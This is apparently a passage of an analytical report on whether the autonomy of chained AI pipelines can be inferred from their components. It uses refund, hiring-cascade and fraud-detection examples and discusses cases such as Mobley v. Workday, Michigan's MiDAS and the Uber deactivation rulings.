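# Can the autonomy of a chained AI pipeline be inferred from its parts?

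## What does it mean for a pipeline to act autonomously?

An AI pipeline is a chain of models, programs and tools in which each one's output feeds or triggers the next, and the last has some effect on the world. Businesses and public bodies use such chains to sift job applications, stop suspicious payments and answer complaints. Each component usually has a narrow job, such as ranking, flagging, summarising or recommending, but the chain may still produce outcomes that no person decided.

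An online shop might build its refund desk from four components. When a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken, one component reads the complaint, sorts it by type and pulls out the order number. Another scores how likely the claim is to be genuine, from 0 to 1. A writing assistant drafts a decision, and a payment tool sends money to the customer's card if the score is above 0.8. No vendor sold any of these components as a decision-maker, but the customer gets her money within a minute without anyone at the shop reading her complaint.

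The condition "pay if the score is above 0.8" is one of the pipeline's connection rules, not part of any of the four products. Connection rules set what each output triggers, at what threshold, with which permissions, and what happens if no person responds. The shop could leave all four products unchanged and change only this rule, so that every payment waits for a clerk's click. That click would be a human checkpoint, a point at which a person is meant to approve, change or stop an outcome before it takes effect.

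Real pipelines are often less orderly than this one. In a screening cascade, such as software that filters job applications, each stage passes on only some of the cases it receives. In an agentic tool chain, a language model selects each next step based on the results so far, so even the order of the components can vary from case to case.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

Autonomy here means the extent to which outcomes take effect without a human decision on the case. Capability means how well the system performs, and it can change without affecting autonomy. A refund desk that misjudges a third of its complaints is as autonomous as a flawless one if both pay refunds without human approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the same distinction from the designer's perspective in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A developer can choose how often an agent must stop for its user without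 changing its model or tools. The developer can therefore give a very capable agent little autonomy or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task.

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil propose that a company rate each AI system twice, from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what the company allows it to do. They compare this with employment, where someone fully able to do a task may still need a signature first. At A1, a person calls the tool for one task at a time. At A5, people write the policy beforehand, and the system makes and carries out decisions under it.

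Their table also limits a system's permitted autonomy by its capability, so a C1 system, which is only a model or tool, may go no higher than A1. If each part of the refund desk were rated separately, the reader, scorer and payment tool would be rated C1 and the drafting aid C2, so no part would be permitted to go beyond A2, which is advice to a person. But the desk as the shop has connected it runs at A4 or A5, where nobody approves individual actions. Zheng and colleagues ask reviewers to examine a system in its full operating environment, which would catch the mismatch if somebody submitted the refund desk for review as one system rather than as four separate purchases.

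Agency is different from autonomy. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as the capacity to act purposefully in pursuit of goals, and this report uses the word in that sense. Others use it to mean reach. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, count as agency whatever a system can perceive and affect, and they put payments on the highest of their five levels because undoing one is costly. In either sense, a system can be high in one of agency and autonomy and low in the other. Feng and colleagues' example of little agency and much autonomy is an agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. The refund desk is similar. It makes no plans, and if a payment fails it does not look for another way to get the money through. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard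 definition of "agent" in the field, and they too list autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions. So showing that a pipeline is not an agent does not settle whether it acts without people.

### Four stages of one decision

A model from human-factors engineering helps locate where the refund desk makes decisions. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each one a little or a lot, independently of the others.

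One shop might have software read and score every complaint, while a clerk picks the outcome and makes the payment by hand. That desk is highly automated in acquisition and analysis but hardly at all in selection and execution. In another shop, a clerk might read each letter and type in a category, after which a fixed table chooses the refund and a program pays it. Both desks are "partly automated", but that label is nearly useless because the customer's money depends on a clerk's judgement of the outcome only in the first shop.

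In the four-component desk, a connection rule selects the decision by comparing the complaint's score with 0.8. A list of the products and their functions would leave this rule out. The drafting aid looks like the part that selects the decision because its output is worded as one, but the payment tool ignores the draft. If the drafting aid produced a refusal for a complaint that scored 0.85, the money would still go out.

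### Levels by the role of the person

Several research groups have tried to reduce all this to a single scale. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent when needed. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, and either side can plan tasks or take them over. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives feedback while the agent leads. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch. Safin and Balta, who adopt these levels, add that inserting a checkpoint moves only that step of the workflow towards level 4, and removing it moves the step towards level 5.

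Feng and colleagues' definition allows the user to be another AI system, which matters a good deal for pipelines. A payment tool that acts only on command is a level 1 component, the least autonomous kind, and it remains one when the command comes from a score crossing a threshold. They remark that a system made up entirely of level 1 agents would work poorly, because every agent would be waiting for an operator to assign it a task. That is true if the operators have to be people, but an automated trigger can assign the tasks instead, so that no agent has to wait for a person.

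In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems that help keep online services running. They assign each system a level based on the strongest thing it does without a new human decision. L0 software scores, classifies or ranks the data it receives. An L1 copilot retrieves, explains and recommends. An L2 investigator chooses its own queries but changes nothing. An L3 operator prepares or executes a bounded action that a person has explicitly approved. An L4 system detects a problem and carries out reversible actions that people approved in advance, as a policy. Using a larger model or more cooperating agents doesn't raise the level, so a system that only ranks suspected causes stays at L0 even if it uses several models. Of the 22 systems based on language models that they audited, 14 were copilots, six were investigators and only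 two could change anything.

It is tempting to read the rule as "take the highest level among the components". The refund desk shows why that fails.

| Part of the refund desk | Description in isolation | Stage | Level on the scale of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Sorts complaints and extracts order numbers | Acquiring information | L0 |
| Scorer | Rates how likely a claim is to be genuine | Analysing information | L0 |
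| Drafting aid | Recommends a decision in writing | Appears to select a decision | L1 |
| Payment tool | Pays refunds that someone has approved | Carrying out | L3 |
| Whole desk | Pays refunds above a score of 0.8 | All four | L4 or beyond |

The highest level among the components is L3, which assumes that a person gives the approval. When the connection rule gives it instead, no person is involved in individual cases, and the desk behaves as an L4 system. Strictly, it exceeds L4, which covers only reversible actions, because a card payment is hard to reverse. The rule of Zhao and colleagues gives the right answer for the desk only when applied to what the whole desk does.

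### A written rule for adding levels

In driving automation, two functions running together can reach a higher level than either does alone. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed on a sustained basis, but not both at the same time, while a Level 2 system handles both. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and lane centering are each Level 1 features, but a driver who switches both on has a Level 2 system. AAA and Consumer Reports' *Clearing the Confusion* (2022), a sheet of common terms for car buyers, calls this combination "active driving assistance".

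On this scale, two Level 1 features can combine into Level 2 under a public rule, but applying the rule requires more than the labels. Two Level 1 features that both manage speed do not make Level 2, because neither steers. Someone applying the rule has to know which part of the driving each feature performs and whether both are on at the same time, since SAE International bases the level on the features engaged, not on the equipment in the car. Adding more steering and speed aids also does not produce Level 3, which requires a system that performs the entire driving task while engaged, including detecting and responding to objects and events. At Level 2, as at Level 1, the driver must watch the road and supervise. The shop, by contrast, removed its supervisor when it connected its payment tool to a score.

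SAE International assigns levels of driving automation by the manufacturer's design intent and holds that no complete set of tests could verify them. Someone who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car still counts as the user ready to take over. Zhao and colleagues instead record what a system did under evaluation, not what its architecture might permit. Suppose a clerk at a refund desk is supposed to approve each payment, but unanswered cases pay out after an hour. Judged by design intent, the process has a human approver even on a day when the clerk is ill and every qualifying refund goes out without a human decision. Design intent is a sensible basis for telling a driver what to do, but behaviour is a better guide to whether outcomes took effect without a human decision, so the definition of autonomy above is based on behaviour.

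### Deciding the case and deciding the rule

A manager at the refund desk chose 0.8 and could change it to 0.9 tomorrow. This is a human decision on the rule, and it covers every complaint in advance. In a human decision on the case, a person reads the letter about the broken kettle and has the power to say no. At the top levels of the scales above, people make only the decision on the rule. At A5 they authorise the policy before operation begins, and at L4 they define the policy and review exceptions.

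A serious objection to calling such a system autonomous is that it does what the manager told it to do. SAE International avoids the word partly because autonomy means self-governance in jurisprudence, and even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also starts from self-government, and it reports Shrestha's distinction between automated AI, which is a product of design or coding, and autonomous AI, which makes decisions by itself and learns from its environment. By that standard, the refund desk is only automated.

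The objection is right about the meaning of the word. A vending machine gives out chocolate without a human deciding each case, and few people would call it self-governing. But the stricter sense would leave this report with nothing to investigate, because a chain of programs that follow human-set rules could never count as autonomous, however few people were involved. A driverless car would not count either. The looser sense also has precedent. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* itself describes autonomy in AI as involving the absence of direct, real-time human intervention, and SAE International, though it rejected the word, still grades driving systems by what is left for the human to do. This report uses the looser sense, which implies nothing about self-government, and a high degree of autonomy in this sense is not automatically bad.

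The objection does show that rules differ in how much they settle in advance. If the manager orders "refund any item under 20 euros that comes back within 14 days", she knows exactly which customers will be paid, so it is fair to say that she decided all their cases herself. If she orders "refund any complaint scoring above 0.8", the outcome depends on what the scoring model learned from past complaints, and she can't tell whether the kettle complaint will pass until she runs the model. Both desks are equally autonomous by the definition used here, since no person looks at the case in either, but the manager has a much weaker claim to have made the decision herself in the second.

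### How much of the deciding is left to people

Many pipelines fall between the extremes, with a person reviewing only some cases. Their autonomy then depends on two quantities. Review coverage, *c*, is the share of cases that a person looks at before the outcome takes effect. Responsiveness of review, *r*, is the share of reviewed cases whose outcome would stay the same if the machine's recommendation were reversed, because the person's own judgement settles it. Human judgement on the case therefore settles a share *cr* of all outcomes, and the remaining 1 − *cr* is the pipeline's autonomy in practice.

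Suppose the refund desk receives 1,000 complaints a month and a clerk reviews 200 of them before payment, so coverage is 20%. In 50 of those 200, the clerk would reach the same outcome whatever the software recommended. Responsiveness is then 25%, and the clerk's judgement settles 5% of the month's cases. If the shop doubles the clerk's load to 400 and the rush halves responsiveness to 12.5%, the shop could truthfully report that human review had doubled, even though the clerk's judgement would still settle only 5% of cases.

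Coverage is easy to measure from a log. Responsiveness is harder, because a clerk who agrees with the software 98% of the time may be using excellent software or may have stopped reading the cases. Reversing the recommendation on a random sample of cases would distinguish these possibilities. If the clerk pays 90% of claims when the software recommends payment and 15% of comparable claims when it recommends refusal, the recommendation determines the decision in 75% of cases and responsiveness is 25%, assuming that a recommendation never causes the clerk to do the opposite. The measure is strict, because a careful clerk who treats the recommendation as one piece of evidence and lets it decide a close case counts as unresponsive in that case, although she has thought about it. Still, it quantifies the worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other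 evidence shows it is wrong.

### The question

Suppose that every component of a pipeline is accurately labeled, for example as "ranks only" or "acts on approval". These labels determine the pipeline's level of autonomy only if any two pipelines whose components have the same labels also have the same level of autonomy. The refund desk with a threshold and the one with a clerk's click seem to be a counterexample, because they use the same four products but a person decides only at the second.

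A defender of labels could reply that the payment tool's label was incomplete and should have read "pays on any valid signal, whoever or whatever sends it". With labels that full, a buyer might have seen the danger. The dispute is then about how much a label must contain before the whole pipeline's autonomy can be inferred, and whether a label that includes the connection rules still describes a component. Zheng and colleagues write that agentic systems produce autonomous behaviour "that cannot be attributed to any single component in isolation", but they make this part of their definition of such systems and do not demonstrate it. The dispute also affects how pipelines are assessed. An assessor might learn everything necessary from component evaluations, which test one part by itself, or might need an end-to-end evaluation of the whole pipeline, including its people, from the first input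 to the final effect.

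## Who rejects the applicants a recruiter never sees?

Suppose a hospital group advertises ten jobs for billing clerks, and 1,000 people apply. Before a recruiter opens any application, software processes all of them in stages. A parser first copies job titles, dates and qualifications from each CV into database fields. The later stages use these fields instead of the CV, so if this seemingly clerical step misses the second column of a page, the applicant may reach the next stage with no work history.

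Next, applicants answer knockout questions, such as whether they may legally work in the country or hold a required certificate, and a wrong answer ends the application. A ranker then orders the remaining applicants by how well they seem to fit the job. Some employers also use software to score an online test or recorded interview. They either give it to the best-ranked applicants or, as this hospital group does, use the score as another input to the ranking. Finally, a recruiter reads down the list and draws up a shortlist for the hiring managers.

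At the hospital group, the knockout questions remove 400 people. The ranker orders the other 600, the recruiter reads the top 100, and ten get jobs.

| What happened to the application | Applicants | Did a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed a knockout question | 400 | No |
| Ranked below the top 100 | 500 | No |
| Turned down by the recruiter or a manager | 90 | Yes |
| Hired | 10 | Yes |

A person chose every hire, but 900 of the 990 rejections (91%) happened without anybody reading the application. Review coverage is 10% for the whole pipeline, but 100% for hires and 9% for rejections. In general, if the recruiter reads *s* of *N* applications and *h* of those *s* applicants are hired, the unseen share of rejections is (*N* − *s*)/(*N* − *h*). To bring that share below half here, the recruiter would have to read more than 505 applications.

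The imbalance arises because an applicant must pass every stage of screening to be hired, but any one stage can reject her. A recruiter at the last stage therefore takes part in every hire but never sees the applicants rejected earlier. The same pipeline can have almost no autonomy in accepting people and a great deal in rejecting them, so a single figure for its autonomy would be misleading.

### A ranker rejects nobody

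The ranker's vendor could accurately say that its product has never rejected an applicant, since it outputs a list with all 600 names on it. 500 applicants are rejected unread because the recruiter stops reading at 100 and the system emails a rejection to everyone left over once the jobs are filled. Both are connection rules that belong to the hospital group. A clinic with 60 applicants could use the same ranker and read every file before rejecting anyone.

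The recruiter decided how many files to read, and she would have made the same decision whichever 500 people were at the bottom. One could still say that she rejected them herself by stopping. But employers left paper applications unread long before they had rankers, and by the definition used here those rejections were autonomous too. Chance or the order in which applications arrived determined who went unread then, whereas with a ranker, a model's estimate of each applicant does. Coverage is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how the unread applicants were selected.

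The 400 knockouts are easier to attribute. Requiring a billing certificate determines in advance exactly which applicants will be rejected, just as a rule to refund every item under 20 euros determines which items will be refunded, but nobody at the hospital group could have identified the 500 before the ranker ran.

Even the hires depend on the ranker more than the table suggests. If someone reversed the list of 600, the recruiter would read a completely different 100 files, and none of the ten people who got jobs would be among them. Each hire required both her approval and a high place on the list. Experiments on human checkpoints can measure how far recruiters also follow the machine's order among the files they read.

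### How many applications go unread

Good figures on what share of applications recruiters open are hard to find. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a survey by the careers company MyPerfectResume in which 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions and half said their tools automatically reject up to 50% of applications before any human review. "Up to 50%" includes employers whose software rejects only 2%. The question also covers only automatic rejection, so an employer could truthfully answer "none" even if its recruiters never looked past the first page of a ranked list. The survey is some evidence that unseen rejection is common, but it doesn't show how close real employers come to 91%.

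There is better evidence on how heavily rejections outnumber offers. In a lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting product in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). That is about 13 applications per offer. Even if a person had approved every offer, those approvals would cover less than a tenth of the applications.

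### Stages that pass and a chain that fails

Testing a cascade one stage at a time can also miss how differently it treats two groups of applicants. US enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths guideline. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group rate, the agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group with the lower rate.

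Two groups of 1,000 applicants go through a three-stage cascade. At each stage, 50% of the remaining applicants in group A pass, against 42.5% in group B. Since 42.5 is 85% of 50, every stage satisfies the four-fifths guideline. Group A shrinks to 500, then 250, then 125. Group B shrinks to 425, then 181, then 77. Group B's pass rate for the whole chain is 0.85³, or 61%, of group A's, which is far below four-fifths. Even two such stages would fail, at 72%. Three equal stages would each need a ratio of about 93% to keep the chain at 80%.

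An auditor who had kept the three ratios, instead of three verdicts of "pass", could have multiplied them and found the problem. But multiplying works only when each ratio describes the people who reach that stage, and a vendor that tests its product alone will probably test it on different people. Suppose two tests each pass half of group A and half of group B, so each shows perfect parity on its own. In group A the same people pass both tests, so half the group gets through. In group B everyone who passes one test fails the other, so the chain rejects the whole group.

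*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) formalizes this problem. It mainly uses a definition of individual fairness, under which similar people must have similar chances. For a yes-or-no decision, two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them, which measures how different they are for the task in question. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, a fair stage may pass one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8. If they must pass three such stages that decide independently, their chances are 0.729 and 0.512. This gap of 0.217 exceeds the allowed 0.1, so the chain is unfair by this definition even though each stage is fair.

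The order in which an employer considers people can do similar damage. Dwork and Ilvento describe a company that interviews candidates one at a time until it fills the job. Even if it judges each candidate fairly, those with friends at the company may hear of the job first and be interviewed before equally good strangers. If the company knows how many candidates there are, it can solve this by shuffling them before applying the fair test. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no method of choosing a fixed number of people can be fair if the company doesn't know how many candidates there are and they may arrive in the worst possible order. A recruiter who reads applications as they come in faces a version of this problem.

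Components that look unfair alone can also form a fair system, as Dwork and Ilvento show. They conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system cannot establish whether it is fair. In the four-fifths example, a stage with a ratio of 0.7 would fail an audit, but a later stage that favoured group B by 1.2 to 1 would raise the ratio for the whole chain to 0.84, above the 0.8 threshold.

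These results concern disparity, not autonomy. If three successive panels of human readers each passed group B at 85% of group A's rate, group B's overall pass rate would be the same 61% of group A's, even though a person decided every case. A cascade could also treat both groups identically while a recruiter never saw 91% of the applicants it rejected. The results are still a reason for caution about autonomy, because disparity matters and people can measure it exactly, yet an assessor can't infer it from separate tests of the parts.

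Job seekers also face many cascades at once, and most need only one offer. Dwork and Ilvento analyse this situation in college admissions and calculate a student's chance of at least one acceptance by treating the colleges' decisions as independent. If employers' decisions were also independent, someone with a 5% chance at each of 100 employers would have a 99.4% chance of at least one offer. But if all 100 use the same ranker, their decisions may not be independent, and an applicant wrongly ranked low may be rejected by all of them.

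### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that something like this happened to him. He sued Workday in February 2023 and alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use its screening tools and got none of them. His account appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He would click on an advertisement, go to the employer's Workday page and submit a CV that showed his 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Many of the jobs also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. He says one job at Hewlett Packard required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

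If that is true, it is good evidence that no recruiter read the application, but much weaker evidence of what rejected it. A knockout question written by the employer would reject an applicant as fast in the middle of the night as a model trained by Workday.

That difference has become central to the case. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to make Workday an "employment agency" (Law and the Workplace, 2024). He refiled the next month, arguing that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. Workday replied that it merely supplied a tool that implemented the employers' criteria, according to the law firm Seyfarth. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the agent theory proceed, holding that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.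 She dismissed the employment-agency and intentional discrimination claims but kept the disparate impact claims, which concern seemingly neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. A court at this stage assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not determine what the software did.

Lin gave two examples of software makers that take no part in a hiring decision. One makes the spreadsheet in which an employer sorts people by birthdate and drops everyone over 40. The other provides the email program that delivers the rejections. By that reasoning, of the 900 unseen rejections at the hospital group, the 400 knockouts probably resemble the spreadsheet example, provided that the hospital group set the criteria itself. The 500 low rankings look more like participation by the vendor.

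Lin also raised a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Lin reasoned that without liability for agents, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

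By 2025 Workday was arguing that it doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. Lin rejected that argument in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), partly because of Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature. It extracts the skills from a job posting and an application, compares them and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that software can participate in a decision even if it can't reject anyone by itself, and that a person with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation. She allowed Mobley to notify applicants from September 2020 onward who were aged 40 or over and whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened but not recommended. The group includes them only if the employer received that result or the software rejected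 them automatically, and it leaves out people screened only on criteria that the employer alone had selected.

This group differs from the set of applicants whom a machine rejected. It includes a man who scored "low" but whose CV a recruiter read carefully, and it excludes a woman whom the employer's own knockout question removed at one in the morning. Lin also held that the claims belong together regardless of how much weight each employer gave the scores, because the alleged harm is having to compete on an unequal footing. That makes sense for a discrimination claim, but a pipeline's autonomy depends almost entirely on that weight. Workday says that its customers can enable, disable, use or ignore its features, so the same scoring component may be part of one pipeline where recruiters read every file and another where nobody opens a file marked "low".

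Workday told the court that employers had used its platform to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. This often-repeated number is Workday's own rough estimate, which it gave to argue that the group would be too large. It counts all rejections, including those recruiters made after reading the application, so it doesn't measure rejection by AI.

In June 2026, Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and a claim that its software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday called the allegations false and said its AI recruiting tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action.

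Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday describes itself as a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. It adds that for the overwhelming majority of the group there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

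The comparison is a good reason not to blame AI for every rejection that arrives through Workday's website, but it is not strong evidence that the features make no difference. Most applications fail at any employer, so both kinds of employer would reject some applicants whether or not a ranker changed which ones. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for similar applicants with the features on and off.

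Even if Workday's main argument is right and its software made no hiring decision, it may be that no recruiter made one about a particular applicant either. At the hospital group, 500 people were eliminated although the vendor only ranked applicants and the recruiter only stopped reading. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday's tools rejected or discriminated against anyone. Workday has told the court that it can see which customers have switched on its AI features and, with a customer's consent, what score Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. To learn who rejected that applicant, the court would also need to know whether anyone opened the file.

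## When does a fraud flag become a penalty?

A fraud detector only produces a score, as does a system that ranks job applicants. But a low-ranked applicant loses a chance at a job, whereas a fraud flag can cost someone money she already lives on.

Suppose a woman claims unemployment benefit from a state agency. A detector compares her claim with her former employer's wage records and gives it a fraud score of 0.93. One rule flags every claim that scores above 0.9, and another freezes the next payment on every flagged claim. A letter program sends her a questionnaire with a ten-day deadline, but she has moved and never sees it. On the eleventh day, a third rule treats her silence as an admission. The system records a finding of fraud and adds a penalty to the benefits she must repay. When she files her taxes, a collection program takes her refund.

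The detector did nothing after the first night. If the agency instead sent each flag to an investigator who could dismiss it before anything happened to the claimant, the same flag would be advice. The detector's description, "flags suspicious claims", would be accurate either way, like the descriptions of the refund desk's parts.

### What happens to 19,900 honest people

Suppose the agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims, or 4,500, and wrongly flags 2% of the 995,000 honest ones, or 19,900. About 18% of the 24,400 flags are correct. In general, if a share *p* of claims is fraudulent, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the honest ones, the share of flags that are correct is *pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

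Most of the detector's flags are wrong because fraud is rare, but the vendor could truthfully advertise that it classifies 98% of these claims correctly. On a test sample in which half the claims were fraudulent, 98% of its flags would be right.

What a wrong flag does to an honest claimant depends on the agency's rules.

| What a flag triggers | Effect on the 19,900 honest claimants | Does a person decide before money stops? |
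|---|---|---|
| An investigator reads the file | None, unless the investigator takes it further | Yes |
| A letter goes out while payments continue, and an investigator decides | They have to answer questions | Yes |
| Payment stops until an investigator clears the claim | They go without benefits while they wait | No |
| Payment stops, and silence counts as an admission | They go without benefits, and those who don't answer also get a penalty | No |

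If the benefit is $300 a week and clearing a claim takes four weeks, stopping payment on flagged claims withholds $23.9 million from honest claimants and $5.4 million from fraudulent ones. If a flag only prompts an inquiry, the agency keeps paying both groups and may never recover the $5.4 million.

The rule about silence is harder to defend. Suppose 60% of the flagged fraudulent claimants never answer the letter, compared with 20% of the honest ones, who may have moved or not understood it. Silence would then be evidence of fraud, but the silent group would contain 2,700 fraudulent claimants and 3,980 honest ones, so treating silence as an admission would be wrong about 60% of the time.

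### MiDAS with and without staff

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS decided many cases alone and referred others to an investigator. A 2011 state law had funded fraud-detection software, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

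| How the agency first handled the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported an often-quoted error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier state review of only some of the cases. The 85% figure is better because it covers all the automated cases that nobody had appealed.

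Investigators may have helped reduce errors, but the figures don't establish that they halved the error rate, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random. The cases it referred may have had stronger evidence of fraud from the start. The 44% error rate is still very high, amounting to about 9,900 wrong findings in cases that had gone to a person.

Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) had explained many of these errors three months earlier. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases in which staff had some involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, it had averaged the claimant's wages over the quarter. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging makes it look as if he earned $500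 in each of the 13 weeks, so he seems to have hidden eight weeks of work. Even a careful investigator who used the same method would confirm the flag. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

Other reversals depended on information that the agency lacked when it decided. In 15% of them, it reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, relevant information arrived after the decision. Requiring the agency to wait for an answer might have prevented some of these findings without any change to the detector.

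In most of the cases reversed in the full review, claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. So MiDAS may have been much better at finding overpayments than the 85% figure suggests. It went wrong in treating overpayments as fraud, which also requires intent. A single case could also lead to several accusations. A professor named Gray, who had complained to the Department of Labor, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS could send a claimant five or six notices and then a further fraud notice for each.

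The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. People whom MiDAS had wrongly accused won a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### From an inaccurate form to an accusation

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a suspicion of error also became an accusation of fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that the Dutch tax authorities used to score the risk that an application for childcare benefit was inaccurate. A parent can make an application inaccurate by misremembering the number of childcare hours, so even a perfect model of inaccuracy would not identify fraud. Yet the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent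 wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Most were from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately.

DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Using citizenship to choose whom to check can produce results that seem to justify the choice. Suppose citizens and non-citizens both make mistakes on 5% of their forms, but officials check 10% of citizens' forms and 40% of non-citizens' forms. They will find mistakes on 0.5% of all citizens' forms and 2% of all non-citizens' forms, and someone who compares only those percentages may conclude that non-citizens are four times as likely to make a mistake.

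Whether a manual check can correct a bad selection depends on what the official knows about why the file was selected. If the official knows that the claimed hours don't match the nursery's invoice, she can ask for the invoice and settle the matter. If she knows only that the score is high, she has to search the whole file for an unspecified problem, and finding nothing doesn't show that the model was wrong. NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

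### Two reviewers in Kraków

Uber's process for removing drivers suspected of fraud seemed to have a strong human checkpoint. Its software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati. For example, a driver who repeatedly cancelled rides within a short time might be committing "cancellation fraud". Uber said its risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated each signal. Internal protocols required the team to consider facts beyond the software's information, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, the law firm De Clercq reports.

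Some drivers who had lost their accounts argued that Uber's decisions were solely automated, which EU data protection law generally forbids for decisions with serious effects. The Amsterdam District Court rejected this in 2021. It accepted Uber's version of events because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) thought the case clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions.

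In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the opposite view for three of the four drivers. It held that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Biber 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the decisions or what qualifications and knowledge they had. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side, and their deactivation messages gave no details of what they had supposedly done. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there was also no example of the team talking to a driver after a temporary block and then deciding whether to make it permanent. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made real human intervention plausible.

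The court found that Uber had failed to show what the reviewers added, but it did not establish that they ignored the files. Uber had described full review coverage, with two people looking at every case, but offered no evidence of responsiveness. An interview is only a rough sign of responsiveness, since an interviewer can ignore the answers.

The share of flags that reviewers dismiss would be more informative, especially alongside an estimate of how many flags are false. If only 18% of flags are right, as in the benefits example, competent reviewers should dismiss about 82% of them. A team that dismissed 1% would be confirming thousands of false accusations, no matter how many people signed off on each one. But if the software were nearly always right, a 1% dismissal rate could be appropriate.

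### A flag that needs a second look

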